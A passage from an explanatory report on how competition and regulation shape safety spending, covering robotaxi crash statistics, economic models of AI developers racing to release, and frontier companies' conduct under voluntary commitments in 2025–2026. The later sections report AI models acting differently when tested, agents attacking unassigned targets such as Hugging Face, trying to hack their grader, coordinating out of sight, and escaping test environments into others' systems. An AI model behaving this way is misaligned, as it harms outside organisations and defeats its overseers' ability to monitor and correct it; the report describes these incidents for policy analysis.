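| Miles without a driver or monitor | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 3.1 million, January 22 to October 18, 2026 |
| Injury crashes counted | All, whoever was at fault | Only those in which the robotaxi made first contact |
| Injury crashes | About 180 | 0 |
| Company's estimate for human drivers | About 1,020 | 9.1 |

Tesla's rule for counting injuries makes a large difference to the count. It excluded a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo's cars struck the other party in only 11 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so a similar rule would exclude most of Waymo's crashes too.

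If human drivers make first contact in only half of their injury crashes, they would cause about 4.5 injury crashes by Tesla's rule over the same distance, and the chance of their causing none would be about 1%. Tesla's count of zero therefore probably means that its cars cause fewer injuries than average drivers do, provided its reports are complete.

The figures cannot show whether Tesla is as safe as Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's crash rate would have about two injury crashes of any kind in 3.1 million miles, and about a one-in-eight chance of having none. The figures also provide little evidence about deaths, because human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles.

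Tesla's earlier record was less impressive, with 14 crashes reported by mid-January 2026 in roughly 800,000 miles, mostly with monitors on board. The news site Electrek calculated that this was four times the human rate, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (2026). That is probably too harsh, since federal reports include many minor bumps. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were worth reporting to the police, as in the IIHS sample, its rate would be about 3.8 per million miles, close to the human average. The true share may be higher, because NHTSA had by then stopped requiring reports of the most trivial crashes.

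Tesla also withheld its crash descriptions as confidential business information until 2026. The newly public descriptions showed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla first reported one July 2025 crash as property damage only, then changed the report months later to show that someone had gone to hospital.

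Electrek counted eight crashes in the first two months of public rides in the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). That count is hard to interpret because Tesla publishes miles by city but not by type of car, so the Cybercab's crash rate is unknown.

### What the companies responded to

Tesla's behaviour in different states is the clearest evidence that permits change what a company spends. Tesla kept human monitors in its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's permit rules but removed them from most of its service elsewhere, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Paying someone to sit in every car is a large investment in reliability, and Tesla makes it mainly where it has to. This doesn't prove that Tesla spends too little in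 Texas, where monitors may cost more than the crashes they would prevent.

Waymo seems to be motivated by both its reputation and its need for permits. In May 2026 it suspended freeway rides in several cities after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and it recalled thousands of vehicles. According to the news report *Data* (2026), it had no reported crashes of this kind in Phoenix. Waymo gave up revenue there before anyone got hurt, which a company worried only about paying damages would have had less reason to do. Several large cities still have not allowed it to operate, and a good safety record may help persuade them.

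Reputation also seems to matter more here than in aviation, where fatal crashes did little lasting damage to airlines. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Cruise and Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Unlike airlines, which had decades of safe flights behind them, a new robotaxi company has little safety record to reassure people who see a video of a terrible crash.

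Competition may have weakened Cruise's incentive to invest in safety. When its car dragged the pedestrian, Cruise was expanding quickly in the same city as Waymo, and a company that expects a first-mover advantage has a reason to accept more risk. However, nobody has shown that Cruise cut a particular safety measure to keep up.

Careful companies might have been careful without any of these controls. Waymo's record offers some support for this. It publishes its mileage though no law requires it to, and it reports 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 84% fewer in Austin, although Arizona and Texas long demanded much less than California. But Waymo develops its software for all its cities together, so any extra care it took to keep its California permits would also benefit riders in Arizona. Comparing cities therefore can't show whether the controls made Waymo more careful.

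Cruise is better evidence that a company's own character matters, because it operated in the same city as Waymo under the same permits and had a much worse safety record. The permit did not make Cruise careful, but regulators took its cars off the road by suspending the permit.

Even Waymo has needed outside pressure. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, but it issued a recall after NHTSA began investigating. None of the cases had injured a child, so they would not have raised Waymo's injury rate. A required test for stopping at school buses might have found the fault before the cars carried passengers.

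### Britain's required level of driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A car needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and a company must be responsible for how the car drives. Inspectors can investigate incidents, and the government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

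The Act also addresses what went wrong at Cruise by making it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information. The manager whom the company names as responsible for that information can be personally liable, so an executive deciding what to tell a regulator risks more than a fine on the company.

Britain's standard is stricter than matching the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If such people caused half of all crashes but drove few of the miles, careful drivers would have about 2 crashes per million miles, compared with the average of 4.06 in the IIHS study. Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 68% below that average but would be only about 37% below the careful drivers' rate. The real rate for careful drivers is hard to find, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo compares its software in simulations with an attentive,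 sober driver, and British regulators may have to rely on similar tests.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed rules that the government planned to complete by the second half of 2027. The government began asking for evidence on the safety principles in June 2025. That month it also brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, so companies can start carrying passengers before the full standard applies. The pilots come under a separate permit, which requires the consent of local licensing authorities for taxi-like services.

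## Economic models of AI developers competing to release first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in a 2016 model how wanting to finish first could lead AI developers to sacrifice safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could make AI companies underinvest in safety. Economists have since built more detailed models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI.

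A robotaxi crash usually hurts a few people, and the company that caused it bears most of the cost. A frontier AI developer's worst failure could harm everyone, including its rivals, while most of the reward may go to whoever releases first. Tsoy found that competition can raise safety spending among businesses that pay for their own accidents. But competition can reduce safety spending when everyone shares the harm and one developer gets most of the reward.

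### A simple release game

Suppose two developers each have a new AI model nearly ready and can either release it now or test it for a few more months. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Firm A gets | Firm B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 | 10 |
| A releases early, B waits | 14 | 4 |
| Both release early | 6 | 6 |

In a simple model, two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to release early or wait. If B waits, A earns 14 by releasing early and 10 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 6 by releasing early and 4 by waiting. A does better by releasing early in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release early and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Early release by both is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm could gain by changing its choice alone.

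Now suppose a firm that releases early alone earns 9 instead of 14. If both firms are waiting, neither gains by releasing early, so waiting is also an equilibrium. But a firm that waits while its rival releases still gets only 4, so both may release early out of fear that the other will. A promise to wait could end this race if each firm could check that the other was keeping it, whereas with the original payoff of 14, each would break the promise.

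### How large a head start causes a race

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when firms face each of these situations. Their model has two firms and two periods. In the first period, each firm either releases its technology, which may be unsafe, or tests it privately. A firm that releases an unsafe technology has to withdraw it and pay for part of the harm.

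A private test never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a real problem. If 55% of technologies are unsafe and the test catches 80% of those, a technology that passes still has about a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing the technology reveals for certain whether it is safe.

A firm that releases a safe technology first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. This lasting gain is its first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues suggest that it could arise because early users supply data that improves the product, because customers find it costly to switch, or because a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.

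In the simplest case, the test is perfect, so the firm learns nothing extra by releasing early. Suppose a safe technology earns $100 million per period, an unsafe one costs the firm $100 million in liability, and 55% of technologies are unsafe. A firm that releases early on its own expects to lose $10 million in the first period. Suppose also that both firms' technologies share the same flaws, so either both are safe or neither is. The firm's expected gain from going first is the 45% chance that both are safe, multiplied by the extra market share it would keep.

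| Share of the market the first firm keeps | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4.5 million | Both wait |
| 65% | $6.75 million | Both wait or both release early |
| 80% | $13.5 million | Both release early |

At 80%, the gain exceeds the $10 million loss, so each firm releases early whatever its rival does. At 65%, the gain is too small to justify releasing early alone. But if the rival also releases early, the two split the market and each expects to lose only $5 million, which is less than the gain. This version of the race depends on fear of missing out. In both versions, each firm expects to earn $17.5 million over the two periods, compared with $22.5 million if both had waited.

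Choi and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which both firms release early even though their combined profit would be highest if neither did. Shared flaws make such a race more likely. If the two firms' flaws were unrelated, both technologies would be safe only 20% of the time, and the gain from going first with an 80% share would fall from $13.5 million to about $6 million. Companies that build AI in similar ways are therefore more exposed to correlated failure and have a stronger incentive to release early.

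### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

When tests are imperfect, shared flaws can also make firms too slow to release. If two technologies have the same flaws, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe from the other's release, so each would prefer that the other release first.

Suppose the private test catches 80% of unsafe technologies, 59% are unsafe, and the first firm keeps only 55% of the market. With the same $100 million profit and liability, the formulas give these expected payoffs:

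- If both wait, each earns about $10 million.
- If one releases early, it earns about $5 million and the firm that waits earns about $18 million.
- If both release early, each earns $11.5 million.

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases early. But if either one did, their combined profit would rise from about $20 million to $23 million.

This is a mistake from the firms' point of view, but not necessarily from society's. In the same example, early release is better for society only if the harm from an unsafe technology is less than about 1.1 times the combined gain to firms and customers from one period of safe use. If the harm could be catastrophic, the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public.

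A firm may also wait when its technology and its rival's have unrelated flaws. The rival may release first and fail, leaving the firm with the whole market, although the firm learns nothing about its own product from the rival's release.

Choi and colleagues show which error can arise when liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally. In this analysis, they assume that firms avoid a race driven only by fear of missing out.

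| Chance that a technology is unsafe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Nothing, from the firms' point of view, because early release is profitable in itself |
| 50% to 67% | A race if the first-mover advantage is large, or too much waiting if it is small |
| 67% to 73% | Too much waiting |
| Above 73% | Nothing, because firms would delay whether or not they competed |

For example, if an early release has a 60% chance of being unsafe, a race can arise if the first firm would keep more than 75% of the market. A race is possible at such a high risk because the assumed liability is low. If an unsafe release cost the firm 99 times its profit for one period, early release would lose money on average in the first period whenever the risk exceeded 1%.

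### When a firm's interest matches society's

A company without competitors can still release too early, because it doesn't pay for all the harm. It can also release too late, because customers get some of the benefit. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the two effects cancel out when

external harm / the firm's liability = external benefit / the firm's profit.

Suppose a safe product earns the company $100 million and gives customers another $300 million of benefit, while an unsafe one does $2 billion of harm. The company gets a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm, or $500 million. If it had to pay the full $2 billion, it would hold back some products worth releasing.

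With two competing firms, the right liability makes their combined interest match society's, but each firm may still gain by releasing before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data too, so that AI systems become less alike. Since fear of missing out can cause a race even when the first-mover advantage is modest, they think governments may also need to regulate releases directly.

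The model covers when firms release their technology but not how much they spend on making it safer. It also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. This assumption fits a faulty chatbot better than an AI system that thieves have copied or that people can no longer control.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

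In one economic model, dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the industry spend more on speed, which raises the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives. If there are enough firms, they race even though winning has a negative expected value.

A much simpler contest, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Winning safely is worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every firm the equivalent of $900 billion, whoever causes it. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' spending on speed. If it wins, the risk of catastrophe is 20% times the square root of the share of its resources that it spends on speed. A firm that spends a quarter of its resources on speed therefore creates a 10% risk if it wins, so winning is worth nothing on average. If each of n equal firms chooses the share to spend on speed that is best for itself, the risk is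 (n − 1)/(6n − 1).

| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 9.1% | +$9 billion |
| 3 | 35% | 11.8% | −$18 billion |
| 5 | 48% | 13.8% | −$38 billion |
| 10 | 58% | 15.3% | −$53 billion |

In this contest, the expected value of winning turns negative when a third firm joins. All three firms would be better off if none of them raced, but each keeps racing because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stopped. A firm that stops spending on speed while the other two continue has an expected loss of about $106 billion. If it races, its expected loss is about $76 billion, because it has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize.

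*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar result the "cancellation effect". If a firm expects the same catastrophe whether it or a rival builds the technology, only the prize affects its choice. Liability doesn't cancel, because only the firm that released the system has to pay. The paper therefore argues that well-designed liability could discourage unsafe releases even where the worst outcome would leave nobody to sue, because the same faults can cause smaller disasters.

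The result could also explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where he is dean, that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. A firm could sincerely support such rules and still be unwilling to slow down alone.

### What governments could change

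Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some conditions:

- Consolidation leaves fewer firms in the race, so each has less reason to put speed ahead of safety.
- Commitment lets a firm promise convincingly to go slowly, and its rivals respond by slowing down too.
- A cautious public AI project gives society a safer route to the technology and encourages private firms to take more care.
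- Limits on computing power or other resources always delay AGI, but can make it either safer or more dangerous when it arrives.

The effect of resource limits on safety depends on how many firms compete. When there are few, a firm with more resources can spend more on both safety and speed, so a limit may reduce safety work. Above the critical number of firms, a limit may increase it. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours combining policies so that fewer firms compete but each has enough resources for safety.

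This advice partly conflicts with Choi and colleagues' advice. Open-weight models reduce the advantage of releasing first, but they also make it easier for new firms to enter. Which effect matters more depends on whether the new firms can compete at the frontier or only sell products based on older models.

A government could instead tax developers for the harm they cause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why a tax alone can fail when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose releasing a system is worth $10 billion and a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. The regulator puts the chance of disaster at 2%, an expected loss of $20 billion, while the developer puts it at 0.5%, an expected loss of $5 billion. The developer would release the system even if it had to pay for all the harm.

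The regulator could tax the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. But an optimistic developer also expects good news from an early release, so it would test on too many people too soon. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is, which it can't observe, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal.

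The proposal depends on the regulator's judgement, because the model measures social welfare using society's beliefs about the risk. A regulator that was too pessimistic about the risk would block useful products. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the chance that a rival in another country releases first while the regulator waits for test results.

### Whether firms could agree to slow down

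Some writers reject the idea that AI developers are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models two sides that can each build superintelligent AI or pause. Winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs both sides D. If q is the chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth

(1 − q)·W − q·D,

and a pause by both sides is worth zero. Building alone is therefore worse than a joint pause when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, the game resembles the release game with a payoff of 9. Each side prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to build if it does not.

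In the comments, readers dispute the payoffs. One points out that winning might be worth far more to some leaders, for example if they expect AI to extend their lives. If the benefit of winning equaled the harm of a catastrophe, the threshold would rise to 50%. A country might also see less danger in losing to a rival that shared many of its values.

Work on competition between countries is divided too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race. A model by the research organisation RAND suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

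*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm races when it develops at full speed and paces when it stays level with safety research.

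Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, a rival doing the same lowers it by 10%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the leader gets, the formulas give these results for two firms that start level with it:

| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety research | What the firms can sustain |
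|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less by matching its pace. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%.

This model provides the strongest formal evidence that profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government, but it is only partly reassuring. Its firms care only about their own profits, so they would race at a 4% yearly risk of disaster even if the disaster would also harm millions of other people. Real developers may care about those people, which would make it easier to slow down. But if developers underestimate the danger, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume, they may race even when the true risk is high enough that firms who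 knew it could sustain a slower pace.

Secrecy also makes cooperation harder. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so one that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of risk, companies can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. If the risk is high enough, companies can sustain pacing however long the delay is, although with any delay at all they could also end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside each company could report on its unreleased models.

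### The costs of having fewer developers

Merging developers would reduce the pressure to race, but a single developer could still release unsafe technology if its liability was too low. It could also charge high prices and, as Spence's work on monopoly shows, choose the wrong level of quality. Correlated failures would become more likely, and the merger would be hard to undo if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention fear it would mainly protect established companies and their profits.

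### Quantities nobody has measured

In all the models, a large prize for being first can make firms hurry. The models can't show how much AI developers are hurrying now, which depends on the chance of a catastrophe, how many dangerous faults tests miss, how similar the companies' systems are, and how much of the market an early leader keeps. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a modest change in the market share an early leader keeps can make firms wait too long instead of racing.

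Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent. A company that releases later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face less uncertainty about regulation. The leader also has less reason to cut testing short if its customers can switch easily.

Current safety spending is hard to measure because some of it also improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, prevents some accidents but also makes the model easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should therefore lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many ordinary accidents while neglecting research on catastrophic ones. It cites as evidence of this neglect reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A race could explain the rushing, but a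 company with no rivals might also rush its tests to save money or start earning revenue sooner.

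## What leading AI developers did under voluntary safety commitments

Race models predict that a developer will release early when being first is very valuable, and that it will keep a promise to wait only if it can see its rivals waiting too. The leading AI companies have made such promises since 2024, so their conduct can now be compared with these predictions. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training to work on safety, although no law required it. But the delays lasted only weeks, both companies kept releasing products, and outsiders could verify very little of what either had given up.

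### The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each framework to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

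The companies made a strong promise, but each set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. The commitments named no inspector or penalty. A company could also change its approach if it publicly explained why. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these early rules to the first version of a software product, released to find out what is wrong with it. He suggests critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about whether companies keep revising the rules and settle the open questions.

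Some of the revisions loosened the rules. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind, although a footnote added in October 2024 said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

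A clause like OpenAI's is reasonable in the version of the release game where each firm prefers to wait as long as the other does. A competitor that expects others to copy its carelessness has less to gain from being careless. But under such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard at several companies. The company that invokes the clause decides whether its rival's safeguards were worse, usually without being able to see them.

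### Testing before release

Four developers agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine a new model, when it had previously given them months.

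More testing time would help less than it used to, because models increasingly recognise tests. Rodriguez reports that in 2026, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Inspecting a sensing line in Texas is different, because its insulation does not change when someone is looking.

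The release shows that OpenAI treated the lack of an answer as permission to go ahead, though it doesn't show that Astra was dangerous. The race models would predict this choice when a developer has much to lose by waiting. Bengio and colleagues write that, more generally, AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Nobody yet knows how much a given safeguard lowers the chance of a rare disaster, let alone what effect the frameworks will have over many years. In Shavell's model, a firm weighs the cost of care against a known risk at each level of care, but frontier developers have to choose without knowing those risks.

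### The agent incidents and the resignations

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents acted as a group, attacked targets nobody had assigned them, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, models OpenAI was training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and OpenAI found out only after the attack.

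Other companies had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta also disclosed an incident. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. Information Age reported that one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September.

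The immediate damage seems to have been small, but much of it fell on organisations that had no part in the tests. The three-month silence over Medicare suggests that a promise of openness can mean little to the people affected. But OpenAI's 19 cases don't prove that it was the least careful developer, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more to report, just as a hospital that monitors its software will.

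In July, more than 1,200 people at AI companies signed an open letter asking for preparations that would make a slowdown possible. They cited the competitive pressure against any company slowing down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that the companies were investing less in safety than even their own self-interest warranted. If so, competition only partly explains the underinvestment, and the companies were also misjudging their risks, as CrowdStrike and PocketOS seem to have done.

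In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Two resignations are weak evidence of what most employees think, although people in such jobs see far more of a company's safety work than its customers do.

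### Amodei's call to slow down

In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

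Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He wanted governments to require the same of other developers. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and those countries' governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

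Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

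OpenAI's quick promise to match the evaluators fits Amodei's theory of a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies usually take an interest in the practice. Competition for recruits could be a real incentive, because skilled researchers are scarce and know more about safety than most customers. But it works only for practices that recruits notice, and the evidence comes from an executive whose company benefits from the story.

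### Why rivals cannot simply agree

On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. If two companies agree to delay their products or limit their quality, customers get less for their money, just as they would from a cartel that cut production. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

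A company can lawfully slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow, so the subscribers have to show there was an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could keep a slow pace without an agreement, provided each could see how fast the other was moving. But if rivals privately exchange detailed development plans to get that information, they might give a plaintiff useful evidence.

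Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal requirement would better avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule don't need to agree with one another.

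### The White House accord and the evaluators

On September 29, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord calls for controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that hears from both. It creates no legal duties, though Trump described it as morally binding. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves" (Basu, 2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides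 no common auditor or single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and perhaps what the examiner looks for.

Work by the research group METR at Anthropic gave an early indication of how much an outside examiner can achieve. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded in November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying that it could help competitors. Without that evidence, readers could not judge the conclusion for themselves.

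Anthropic has since said that six METR staff will have "employee-like" access. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic decides whether METR gets access at all, so METR has some reason not to offend the company if it wants to return.

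### A delay of six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Anthropic might extend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic continued smaller experiments. It was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment (making models behave as intended) and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also put off the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better.

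Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much later certain capabilities would arrive as a result (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

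| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months |

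Lifland thinks the median figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait for each new generation. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

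These estimates depend on a model of how fast AI can improve itself, and Lifland stresses that the figures for waiting periods are very uncertain. The estimates also measure only time, so they leave out other safety benefits. For example, if a hundred more people make Anthropic's models harder to steal, that reduces a risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would.

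An outsider also can't easily confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic alone set the original date and will decide when the work is finished. But the company had already said in an October filing to investors, before its shares began trading, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would have been a legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

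### What a capability limit should measure

OpenAI proposed tying restraint to what models can do. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI better. Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed people, with stronger safeguards required at each.

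The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with lower scores being better. OpenAI published the logarithms of its models' scores on a fixed sample of company code, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for recent models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

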